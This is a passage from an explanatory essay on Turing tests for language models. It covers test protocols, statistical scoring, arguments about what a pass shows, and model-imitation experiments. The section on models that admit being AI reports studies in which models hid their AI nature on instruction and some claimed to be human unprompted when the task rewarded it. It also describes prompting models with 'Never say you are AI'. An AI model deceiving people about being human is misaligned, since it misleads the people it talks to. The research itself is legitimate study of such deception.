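An organiser can also choose witnesses who share a background with the judge, which seems to have helped the San Diego students and the rock climbers. But a shared background isn't always enough. ChatGPT 5.2 passed as a member of the Finnish majority, which even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found hard to do in an earlier imitation game without AI. Segersven and Henttonen argue that a community needs recognisable signs of membership and judges with a realistic idea of what AI can reproduce.

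The judge and witness must not be able to identify each other by a private joke or a prearranged word. Kurzweil's rules exclude witnesses the judges know personally or by reputation. They also bar witnesses from using machine intelligence, so witnesses need supervision now that they can paste a question into a chatbot.

### How long the conversation should last

A long test leaves room for harder problems and follow-up questions, but it takes many hours. One trial under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules takes 24 hours of interviews, and a full session has at least three trials. Three trials produce nine verdicts on the machine in 72 hours, which is enough time for 864 five-minute games.

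More time doesn't always produce better verdicts. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, and the judges still did no better than chance. *Inverse Turing Bench* found no simple relationship between a conversation's length and how accurately people or programs judged it. Two hours of chat about films may add little to the first five minutes, so a long test should require judges to do things that a short test has no time for.

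### What the judge may ask

Dennett made the best-known case for letting judges ask anything. In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, he called the unrestricted test the only one of "any theoretical interest at all" and argued that people underestimate it because they forget about off-the-wall questions. One of his examples, borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, concerns a committee that denied a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. A reader knows that "they" means the group, but it would mean the committee if the sentence said "feared" instead of "advocated". Grammar doesn't settle this, so the reader has to know something about committees, protests and permits. A judge can invent any number of such questions on any subject.

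Dennett compared the test to a quick way of recognising a great city. A city qualifies if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all this almost certainly offers much else. But the method fails if a small town learns of the list and buys a Rembrandt. Similarly, a few surprising questions can reveal a wide range of ability only if the machine's developers haven't prepared for those questions.

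Restrictions make a machine's task much easier. The first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, limited each conversation to a single topic because no program of the time could have succeeded in an open one. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so answers that made no sense could pass as whimsy.

There are still reasons to limit some questions. Feigenbaum's restriction to a single field makes the test narrower but lets the judge go much deeper. Limits can also protect privacy, since witnesses shouldn't have to reveal a real name or employer to prove they are human. Kurzweil's solution is to let every candidate invent a life history. This protects the witnesses but takes away one of their best ways of proving they are human, because the judge can no longer treat a false statement as a sign of a machine.

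### What each side earns

Most experiments have paid people for taking part, regardless of the result. The Finnish participants, for instance, entered a raffle for four €50 gift cards. Flat payment is simple and attracts a wider range of people, but it gives a tired judge no reason to ask another difficult question.

A harder test should pay judges for correct verdicts and human witnesses for being recognised as human, so that both gain from exposing the machine. It should also pay the people who write the persona prompt when the machine passes as human. Otherwise, a correct verdict may only show that nobody tried very hard to disguise the machine.

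### Why a failure may say little

Expert judges can identify a machine by quirks that have little to do with its capabilities. One judge in the public San Diego test began by asking how many words the question contained. The machine answered eight instead of nine, and repeated the mistake when challenged. The human answered correctly and seemed puzzled by the follow-up. After two questions, the judge knew which was the machine, but not whether it could write a contract or find a flaw in software.

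A machine can also lose by being too good. Feigenbaum noticed that a judge in his own test would immediately recognise an "ultraintelligent" computer, because it would offer correct theories that no human had yet reached. At the 1991 Loebner contest, three judges even mistook a human Shakespeare expert for a computer, at least one of them because she knew so much.

A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of experienced forecasters, argues that people might still find ways to tell an AI from a human long after it had transformed the economy or become capable of taking over the world. Anyone relying on a pass in a demanding test as a warning could therefore wait too long.

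With expert judges, a pass can be much stronger evidence about ability than a failure. Suppose the judges expose 99% of machines that can't do a certain job, and 90% of machines that can, because capable machines also have odd habits. A pass is then ten times as likely from a capable machine (10% against 1%), so it is strong evidence of ability. A failure is almost as likely from a capable machine as from an incapable one (90% against 99%), a likelihood ratio of 0.91, so it barely changes the odds. If judges get better at spotting quirks, a failure becomes even less informative about ability.

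Organisers can recover some of the lost information by recording how the judge identified the machine. The judge may have noticed that it lost track of a three-step argument, which is a weakness, or that it answered a chemistry question too well, which is not.

### Models that say they are AI

Many developers train their models to tell people they are AI, as disclosure rules in the EU and parts of the US require in some settings. A model that does this during a test can end the game at once, so an organiser has to deal with the problem beforehand.

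The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the problem in *RealityTest*, using questions that real people had written. When asked directly, 17 text models admitted to being AI in between 8% and 92% of their replies, depending on the model. Adding "Never say you are AI" to their instructions lowered the rates to between 3% and 27%. Wynne tested eight leading models in *Is This a Bot?*. All of them hid that they were AI when told to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it.

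An instruction is therefore usually enough for a short test, but even a low rate of admissions matters more over two hours, because the judge can ask repeatedly. If a model admits to being AI 27% of the time when asked, and each reply is independent, a judge who asks five times has a 79% chance of getting an admission. At 3%, the chance is 14%. An organiser can measure the rate in advance and choose a model with a low one, or ask the developer for a version without this training. The organiser should report any remaining admissions separately in the results.

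### A protocol for a two-hour expert-judge test

The following three-party design uses open questions because of Dennett's argument. Its length and use of expert participants come from Metaculus. The sums of money and numbers of people are suggestions.

1. **Judges.** Recruit people who use language models every day and know their common failures. Give each of them ten 15-minute practice games against a model with a persona prompt, but not the model under test, and tell them the answer after each game. Keep 25 people who identified the human at least eight times. Someone who guesses will manage this about one time in 18. If too few people qualify, take the best scorers and publish their scores.

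2. **Human witnesses.** Recruit 50 people with similar knowledge of AI, and pair them with judges from the same profession whom they have never met. Have them type in a supervised room without a phone, a web search or an AI system. Explain that their task is to be recognised as human.

3. **The machine.** Let a separate team write the persona prompt and try it out on people who won't be judges. The team must then leave it unchanged. Turn off the machine's web search, and measure how often it admits to being AI under the final prompt.

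4. **The conversation.** The judge exchanges text messages with both witnesses at once for two hours, with a short break in the middle. Limit messages to 1,000 characters, and delay the machine's replies for as long as a person would need to read and type. Nobody may finish early.

5. **The questions.** Judges may ask anything that a person can answer in text, except for names and other details that would identify someone. Both witnesses may invent a life history. Judges must spend at least 30 minutes on problems that take several steps, and in the second hour they must return to something from the first. They write their own problems and keep them secret until the last game.

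6. **The games.** Each judge plays four games against the machine under test and one against an older model without a persona prompt, in random order. Don't tell the judges which model they face. If they often miss the older model, they aren't good enough for their other verdicts to count as expert ones.

7. **The pay.** Pay judges and human witnesses $50 an hour. After a correct verdict, the judge and the witness each get another $100. After a wrong one, the team that wrote the persona prompt gets $200. The 125 games then cost at most $50,000, plus the practice games and staff.

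8. **The verdict.** The judge names the human, gives a confidence rating and marks the message that settled the matter.

9. **The reasons.** Two people who don't know each other's answers sort the correct verdicts by what gave the machine away: something it couldn't do, something it did too well, a habit of style, or an admission that it was AI. Agree on examples of each beforehand. Segersven and Henttonen initially disagreed on 39% of the rounds they sorted.

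10. **The record.** Fix the pass mark before the first game. Afterwards, publish the win rate, the sorted reasons, the persona prompt and, with the participants' consent, the transcripts. Run AI judges and a detector on the same transcripts and report their results separately.

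## Scoring a test and deciding whether it was passed

After a test, the organiser uses the verdicts to decide whether the judges could tell the machine from a human. That question has an exact statistical meaning, and most published passes provide weaker evidence on it than their win rates suggest.

### The distance between human and machine

Suppose a judge could repeat the same interview with human witnesses any number of times. Some transcripts would be common and others rare. Call this distribution of transcripts P, and the machine's distribution Q. If P and Q are identical, every judge can only guess.

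The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), measures how different the human's and the machine's distributions over transcripts are. For any set of transcripts, such as those in which the witness admits to not knowing something, the human and the machine each have some probability of producing a transcript in the set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no transcript in common.

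*Lecture 11*, from a course on randomised algorithms, explains the distance with a guessing game that works like a two-party test. A fair coin decides which of two distributions a sample comes from, and a player who sees only the sample has to name the source. The best possible player is right with probability

1/2 + TV(P, Q)/2

This player simply names whichever source was more likely to produce the sample, as *Lecture Notes 27*, on statistical distances, proves.

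For example, suppose the human says something the machine never would in 20% of conversations, and the machine says something no human would in 20% of its own. All other conversations are equally likely from either. TV is then 0.2. A two-party judge recognises the witness for certain in 20% of games and guesses in the other 80%, so the judge is right 60% of the time.

In a three-party test, the same judge has two chances to notice something. At least one witness gives itself away in 36% of games, and the judge guesses in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 68%. A second witness cannot raise accuracy above this level. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) reports a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues which implies that accuracy with one human and one machine witness cannot exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. Sometimes the second witness adds nothing, for instance if each witness may give only a single yes or no.

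Longer conversations also help an ideal judge. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that any difference between P and Q, however small, becomes detectable with enough independent samples. If the two-party judge in the example held ten independent conversations with the same witness, accuracy would rise from 60% to about 95%. Real judges miss much of the evidence that distinguishes P from Q, which may be why the extra ten minutes in San Diego helped so little.

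### Why a pass is relative to the judges

P and Q depend on what the judge asks. Questions about the weather may produce nearly the same answers from both witnesses, while a request to count the words in a sentence may let the judge tell them apart at once. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), judges facing the same model without special prompting were right 28 times out of 41 in a simple version of the test and 27 times out of 29 in an enhanced one.

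In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define passing relative to a particular judge. A machine passes if that judge is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small allowance. They also consider a version that would hold for every possible judge, but conclude that there is no good way to test it, because there are infinitely many things a judge might say. A judge's accuracy therefore gives only a minimum for the difference between human and machine. Even if judges score 50%, a better judge may still find a difference.

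### "Not significantly below 50%" is not "equal to 50%"

Llama 3.1 with a persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against students in San Diego, or 45%. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%. But a real difference can also go undetected when there are too few games. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true win rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 36% to 55%, and at 36% the students would be right 64% of the time.

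This rule makes small tests easier to pass. Suppose judges identify a machine 60% of the time. In a 20-game test, the machine fails at the usual 5% level only if it wins five games or fewer, so it passes 87% of the time. In a 1,000-game test, it would almost never pass. Among the online participants, GPT-4.5 and Llama also met the rule when neither had a persona prompt, winning 32 of 76 games and 33 of 70. Both played about half as many games there as the versions with a persona.

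Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires them to confirm a null result, and they rely on the ELIZA games as a safeguard. ELIZA won only 11 of its 60 games against students, so the test could evidently detect a gap of about 30 points, but this does not show whether it could detect a gap of 10.

### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the organiser decides how far from 50% a win rate may be and still count as close, say ten percentage points. The organiser then runs two statistical tests, one to rule out a true win rate of 40% or less and the other to rule out 60% or more. The machine passes only if both are ruled out. Llama's result with the students fails because it doesn't rule out 40%.

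*BEAGLE* (2026) used this method on a program that imitates students' work. 71 people made 852 judgments and were right 52.8% of the time. The paper first treats the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.053) as a sign that the imitations are hard to distinguish, which is the mistake described above. It then tests for equivalence using d′, a measure of how well judges discriminate, corrected for any general leaning towards one answer. These judges leaned towards "real" and correctly identified 63% of the real work but only 43% of the imitations.

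Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the judges scored 0.15. The test ruled out values beyond 0.3 in either direction (p = 0.038). That margin is reasonably strict, since a judge with no bias toward either answer would be right 56% of the time at 0.3. But the result is fragile, because a standard error less than 10% larger would have overturned it. The standard error may be too small, since it matches what 852 independent judgments would give, although each person made about 12.

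The choice of margin is open to dispute, so it is also useful to report the smallest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in an experiment on whether language models can report on their own computation. For a win rate w over n games, the smallest margin at the 5% level is approximately

margin = |w − 0.5| + 1.645 × √(w(1 − w)/n)

Adding the same error term to the judges' observed accuracy gives an upper limit on how accurate they might really be. The table shows the results of both calculations for the main three-party results.

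| Machine with persona prompt | Wins | Smallest margin around 50% | Upper limit on judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, both groups, 5 minutes | 185 of 254 | 27 points | 32% |
| GPT-5, online, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 16 points | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, online, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 12 points | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, students, 5 minutes | 49 of 108 | 13 points | 63% |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | 16 of 33 | 16 points | 66% |

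None of these results places the machine within ten points of 50%. The Finnish win rate is the closest, but it comes from the fewest games. The 15-minute games support the firmer conclusion that online participants could do little or no better than chance at finding the human.

### How many games a test needs

Suppose an organiser wants an 80% chance of a significant result (two-sided, at the 5% level) if the judges can tell the difference. This takes about 194 games if the judges' true accuracy is 60%, and about 783 if it is 55%. Halving their advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of games needed, the same rule *Lecture 11* gives for detecting a biased coin.

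Showing equivalence takes slightly more games. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, an organiser needs about 214 games for an 80% chance of showing that it is within ten percentage points of 50%, and about 857 to show that it is within five. The two-hour protocol above produces 100 games against the machine under test, which is enough to detect judges who are right 64% of the time but too few to show that experts are close to guessing.

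These numbers assume independent verdicts, but a good judge tends to be good in every game. If each judge plays m games and any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, dividing the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent games. With four games per judge and a correlation of 0.1, 100 games are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. The San Diego five-minute test largely avoided this problem, because no judge talked to the same persona-prompted model twice.

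Repeated games have an advantage, though, because only they can show which judges are reliably better than others. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical abstraction, made by pooling the verdicts of many judges. If judges are right 55% of the time overall, all of them may be slightly better than chance, or one in ten may always find the machine while the rest guess. In the second case, a bank could hire the reliable judges to screen callers. Four games per judge are too few to identify them, since about one guesser in 16 gets all four right.

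### When the machine wins too often

If the San Diego judges had reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5, they would have been right 73% of the time. By the three-party limit given earlier, that accuracy requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.26, so an ideal two-party judge of the same conversations would be right at least 63% of the time.

Whether a win rate this high counts as a pass depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about impersonation only needs to know whether judges pick the machine at least as often as the person, so a one-sided rule like that of Mitropolsky and colleagues is enough. A researcher who wants to replace human survey participants with a model needs a two-sided rule, which GPT-4.5 fails.

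### Small panels and repeated attempts

A panel of three judges can produce a pass by luck. Suppose each judge spots the machine 75% of the time, independently of the others, and the machine passes by fooling at least two. The chance of a pass is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16%

If the developers try five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 57% when calculated from the unrounded value of the 16%. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker machine and for one that judges can't tell from a human.

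| Chance of fooling each judge | Passes a single attempt | Passes at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 25% | 16% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

The indistinguishable machine is about 3.2 times as likely to pass a single attempt as the machine that judges usually spot. If the developers announce only that their machine passed at least once in five attempts, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.7. A failure is weak evidence too, because the indistinguishable machine fails half its single attempts.

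The judges' errors may not be independent. If a trick fools either all three judges or none, a machine that each judge spots 75% of the time will pass a single attempt 25% of the time, and will pass at least one of five attempts 76% of the time. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules partly guard against luck by adding a ranking requirement to the two-out-of-three rule, but three judges are still very few.

### What to report instead of pass or fail

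A machine can pass because its answers contain nothing that distinguishes them from a human's, which *Beyond pass or fail* calls a failure of encoding, or because the judges overlook the differences, which it calls a failure of readout. To separate the two, the study collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving things like irony and deception. It kept only correct answers, paired each machine answer with a human one and showed each judge a single pair.

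A simple statistical model using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typos, identified the source in 98% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5. People did much worse, especially with GPT-5. Their d′ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick the human's. When GPT-5 judged its own answers against human ones, its d′ was about 2, and the study's method of calculation allows at most about 2.6.

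People therefore had trouble spotting GPT-5's answers largely because they missed signs that were in the text. Many still treated length as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. The San Diego passes probably had a similar cause, since GPTZero did far better than the judges on a selection of those games. However, the GPT-5 study used single written answers and didn't tell the model to imitate a person, so its 92.5% figure may not apply to a model trying to pass as human in conversation.

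People also did better when asked to pick the AI than when asked to pick the human, although the two tasks are logically the same when there is one of each. A judge's stated reasons need to be checked against its choices. GPT-5 said it took detail and readability as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated them as signs of a human. People's explanations matched their choices better, though far from perfectly.

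A useful report of a test therefore includes:

- the wins and games for each machine and each group of judges, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated games;
- the margin set in advance and the smallest margin the data support;
- in a two-party test, the judges' accuracy with humans and with machines separately;
- the number of games per judge and how much the judges differed;
- the exact question put to the judges, and the kinds of thing they asked the witnesses;
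- the results for a weak machine such as ELIZA, and for a program judging the same transcripts;
- the number of attempts, including any that nobody announced.

For Llama and the students, the main result would read: "Students picked the machine as the human in 49 of 108 five-minute games (45%, 95% interval 36% to 55%). The data are enough to show that the win rate is within 13 points of 50%, but not that it is within ten. No student judged this machine twice. ELIZA won 11 of 60 games."

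## What a pass shows about capability

A win rate measures how well a machine imitated people in front of particular judges. How much we can infer from it about the machine's other abilities depends on how closely imitating a person is linked to having a person's abilities. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about that link for decades, and in 2026 an experiment with language models began to measure it.

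### The case for free questioning

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model may have seen the questions in training or learnt a shortcut that works only on that set. Jones and Bergen regard the Turing test as a useful complement because the judge makes up the questions during the game and can follow up on any answer that looks weak. A developer can't train a model on those questions in advance.

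Unrestricted questions also work as a random sample of what a machine can do. Suppose a machine fails one in ten of the problems a judge might set, while the human witness solves them all and the judge notices every failure. The machine will solve four randomly chosen problems in a row 66% of the time, but 40 in a row only 1.5% of the time. A judge who asks enough questions will therefore find any common weakness without knowing about it in advance. Dennett's argument for unrestricted questions relies on the same idea.

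The argument from free questioning depends on judges setting problems. The San Diego judges seldom did, so a pass there mainly shows that a machine can make small talk. The argument is sound, but it supports tests with expert judges much better than the tests that models have passed so far.

### A machine with stored answers

According to Jones and Bergen, Turing also argued from fairness that if people can't tell a machine from a human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tries to refute the idea that behaviour alone could determine whether something is intelligent. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

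Judges in a Turing test may mistake a mindless program such as ELIZA for an intelligent one, or may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. To avoid these weaknesses, Block leaves out the judge and considers a system that can reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including ones nobody happens to make. He argues that even this capacity isn't enough for intelligence.

Block's counterexample is a detailed version of the look-up machine that Shannon and McCarthy had imagined. Programmers list every possible one-hour conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines and takes its next reply from one of them. He concludes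 that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) thinks people have accepted this conclusion too quickly. The argument requires a complete table rather than a collection of tricks, a fixed time limit, and judges who can't compare notes, since they might notice that the same table governs every conversation. If a message can have 500 characters and a keyboard offers 95, there are about 10⁹⁸⁹ possible full-length opening messages, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

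McDermott then describes how such a table could be made without a programmer having to think of the replies. If a computer model of a human mind is possible, another program could in principle convert it into a table by working out every reply in advance and storing the results. The table would be an optimised version of the original mind, with the same intelligence, but would last only one hour. McDermott argues that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table thinks, but doesn't claim to have proved that it does.

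Which of them is right hardly matters for capability. A table that stored a sensible reply to every remark in an hour's conversation could draft a contract or find the fault in a computer program within that hour. But Block's example exposes a problem with extrapolation. The machine's abilities end where its stored conversations end, so a perfect performance for an hour is no evidence of how it would perform after that.

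Language models have a milder form of this problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act as well as talk, accepts that current models can pass the Turing test and many other tests of behaviour. It adds that the behaviour is often brittle, so a small change to a task can make a model go wrong, and that what models write is sometimes a poor match for what they do as agents. A judge may discover the brittleness by varying a problem, but cannot discover the mismatch from text alone.

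### Subcognitive questions

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test is too strict a test of intelligence because it detects only the human kind. He compared it to a test for flight devised by islanders whose only flying animals are seagulls. They decide that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so a helicopter would fail.

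French thought a judge could always expose a machine with what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form over a lifetime without noticing. For example, the judge might first have a sample of people rate, from 0 to 10, how well the invented word "Flugblogs" would suit a breakfast cereal as a name, and then ask the same question in the test. A machine that had not grown up among people would have no way to arrive at a typical rating.

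French's prediction has turned out to be about half right. Language models pick up many human associations from the text they learn from. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could barely tell machines' word associations from people's, but trained classifiers did much better, so a judge with French's statistics might still identify the machine.

The objection is another reason to discount failures, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a pass. On French's view, a pass would be even more impressive than Turing supposed.

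### Gullible judges and research goals

Other critics think the test is too easy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, calls it a test of human gullibility. His main example is Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that passed by the 30% rule in 2014. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, and when it couldn't give a sensible answer, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. When asked whether it read *The New Yorker*, it said it read so many books it couldn't remember which. Marcus thinks the program contributed nothing of lasting value to AI. The computer scientist Wendy Hall made a similar point at the London meeting that *Communications of the ACM* reported, saying that Turing had overestimated human intelligence.

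A three-party test offers some protection against gullible judges, as ELIZA's low win rate shows. Marcus objects that ChatGPT had a lower win rate than ELIZA when it had no persona prompt, but this is true only of GPT-4o, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Marcus's complaint about the persona is stronger. Goostman posed as a boy writing in a foreign language, which hid the program's limits because people don't expect such a boy to know much. GPT-4.5 posed as an introverted teenager, which hid abilities the model did have. A judge who accepts "no idea lol" from either program can't tell from that reply whether it knows the answer.

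Marcus would prefer a comprehension challenge, in which a machine watches a new television programme and answers questions about it. He estimates that writing fresh questions and scoring the answers properly might cost $25 million to $50 million. Free questioning is valuable because the machine has not seen the questions before, and this challenge keeps that advantage without requiring the machine to seem human.

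Marcus also quotes Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". This is hard to dispute as advice to researchers, because a laboratory that aimed to pass would spend money teaching a model to make typing errors. But the test can still be a reasonable measurement, as long as nobody trains a model specifically to pass it.

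### Humanlikeness and the missing top of the scale

In their published paper, Jones and Bergen refine Bergen's view that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. They propose that a judge has ideas of how people and AI behave, and picks as human the witness who fits the idea of a person or clashes with the idea of an AI. In 1950, a lack of intelligence would have been the most obvious sign of a machine. Now that machines do well at mathematics and chess, judges look for other signs. A model's win rate could therefore change as people's expectations of AI change, even if the model stays the same.

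To seem human, a machine must be able to follow a conversation, remember what it has said and answer to the point, which ELIZA could not do. Above that level, a higher score is not a reliable sign of greater ability.

Capable models can score badly. GPT-4o had far more knowledge and skill than ELIZA, but without a persona prompt it won about as few games. Models of very different ability can also get similar scores. GPT-5 was about a year newer than Llama 3.1 and much stronger at mathematics and programming, but their win rates were about the same in the 15-minute games.

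The test cannot register superhuman ability. A machine that equals people in every field and one that far exceeds them must both be indistinguishable from a person to pass. The second machine must hide more of what it can do, and it may fail if it doesn't. Win rates above 50% don't show superhuman ability either, because they mean only that judges found the machine more human than the human witness.

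At best, a pass indicates that the machine roughly matches or exceeds the human witness at the things the judge examined. The machine could be much better, so a pass is not evidence that its abilities stop at human level.

### Models imitating one another

The standard Turing test can't measure ability above human level because the target is always a human. Mitropolsky and colleagues' Generalized Turing Test lets the target be any system. Model A tries to pass as model B, and a fresh copy of B is the judge. As the test is defined, the judge is talking to another copy of itself in half of the games.

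This arrangement should make imitation depend more on ability. A weak model can copy a strong one's tone, but it can't produce a correct proof that only the strong one could find. To test this, Mitropolsky and colleagues ran every pairing of nine models available in April 2026, including each model with itself. They ran 40 games for each pairing among three leading models and 25 for every other pairing, for a total of 2,160.

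Each model's overall score is the average of its judging accuracy and its fooling rate, which is how often the other models mistake it for themselves. The last column below gives each model's rank on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Fooling rate | Judging accuracy | Overall score | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 77% | 1 |
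| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% | 75% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 68% | 71% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% | 66% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 58% | 57% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 45% | 47% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 51% | 45% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 45% | 9 |

The two rankings are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement), even though the games contain no benchmark questions. This is the best experimental evidence so far that success at imitation can track ability.

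In an ordinary Turing-style test, however, the machine's only task is to fool the judge. Ranking the nine models by fooling rate alone gives a correlation of 0.73 with the benchmark index. DeepSeek V3.2, sixth on the index, has a slightly higher fooling rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is first. Four models are within three percentage points of one another, and differences that small aren't meaningful with about 200 games per model. The fooling rates separate a strong group from a weak one, but they can't be used to rank the strong models.

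GPT-5.4 has the highest fooling rate by a wide margin. It imitated Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 games, and Opus accepted it as a copy of itself in every one. GPT-5.4 was a poor judge because it almost always answered that it was talking to a different model. It recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39 games.

Mitropolsky and colleagues also fixed the number of questions in some games. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus was right 40% of the time after one question and 90% after three or more. When Opus imitated Gemini, Gemini's accuracy rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% with more questions. Extra questions didn't help Ministral 8B, the smallest model, which Gemini fooled nearly every time. This fits the mixed results from longer tests with people, since extra time helps only judges who can use it well. Letting judges decide when to stop may also be a mistake. When Opus could choose when to end the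 game, it caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games (55%), although the fixed-length comparison used fewer games.

The model judges relied heavily on style. In 88.5% of the conversations that Mitropolsky and colleagues classified, the judge asked about things like identity, formatting or the other model's rules. The judge set a problem or asked a factual question in 62.6% of conversations, but did so without also asking about style or identity in only 7.2%. The model judges still tested substance far more often than people do. In the San Diego studies, only 3% of the human judges' conversations involved logic or mathematics.

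To find out how much style mattered, the experimenters told some judges to ignore it and to set at least one real problem. Under these instructions, Opus caught Gemini in 1 game out of 25, and the number of games in which it caught Qwen3 32B fell from 24 to 7. When the instructions also asked for difficult problems, these counts rose to 5 for Gemini and 15 for Qwen. Only Ministral 8B did no better than before, and Opus still caught it in 24 games out of 25. Other judges changed less, but at least for Opus, one problem was enough to expose a very weak imitator, while detecting better ones depended mostly on style.

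Knowledge of the target also affected how well models imitated it. In one version, the imitator could interview a copy of the target before the game, and Gemini's imitation of Opus went from clearly distinguishable to essentially indistinguishable. Gemini had learnt how Opus writes, much as a persona prompt teaches a model how a teenager writes, but it hadn't become any better at mathematics or programming. Some other imitations became worse, apparently because the model caricatured what it had seen.

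Mitropolsky and colleagues studied nine models from a single period, and they say that agreement with benchmarks doesn't establish that the test measures general intelligence. The result may also apply less well to models imitating people, because in many of the pairings the imitator had to keep up with a stronger system and could lose for lack of ability. On most academic subjects, a current model imitating a person has to conceal what it knows instead. The correlation is therefore better evidence about machines weaker than their target than about stronger ones.

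### The argument in *Nature*

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) answered yes, using the Turing test as one step in a much larger argument. Their co-author Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the San Diego experiments.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes their main argument about method. They argue that people infer understanding in one another from behaviour, without looking inside each other's heads, and that the evidence accumulates even though no single test is decisive. They want machines to be judged by the same standard.

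Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three levels of evidence. The "Turing-test level" consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which Chen and colleagues don't demand because hardly any humans make them. They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two.

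A pass in a Turing-style test supports only the lowest level of their case, and nearly all the support for their conclusion comes from the expert level. Someone who already knows that a model solves PhD-level problems in several fields learns little more about its ability from hearing that it can also chat like a student. Critics of the Turing test may therefore be right about the test without weakening the conclusion much.

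In a reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) questions whether behaviour can be compared in this way at all, and argues that only the human mind is a black box. According to Vannacci, engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text, which explains the models' behaviour without assuming intelligence, while human behaviour has no comparable explanation.

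This fails as an argument about capability, because no one can infer from the fact that a model predicts text whether it can prepare a tax return. As Leon Bergen says in Johnson's summary, researchers have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. They have to test for those abilities, and the results are equally useful whether or not the word "intelligence" applies.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection, about evidence, in the comments at Daily Nous. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that many people have been making objects that only look like fruit, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, fluent conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a person, but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce fluent text. Maudlin denies that this is prejudice, because a rational person considers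 where the behaviour came from.

Convincing imitation lowers the likelihood ratio because a system can then pass without having the capability, just as someone who has rehearsed from a phrasebook can order dinner in French without speaking the language. Chen and colleagues are right that a machine deserves the same kind of test as a human, but it doesn't follow that the same result is equally strong evidence about both.

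Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a third reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*. They point out that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to sort photographs by whether they showed people. They could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human raters about the reliability of news sources, but used different criteria. When the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

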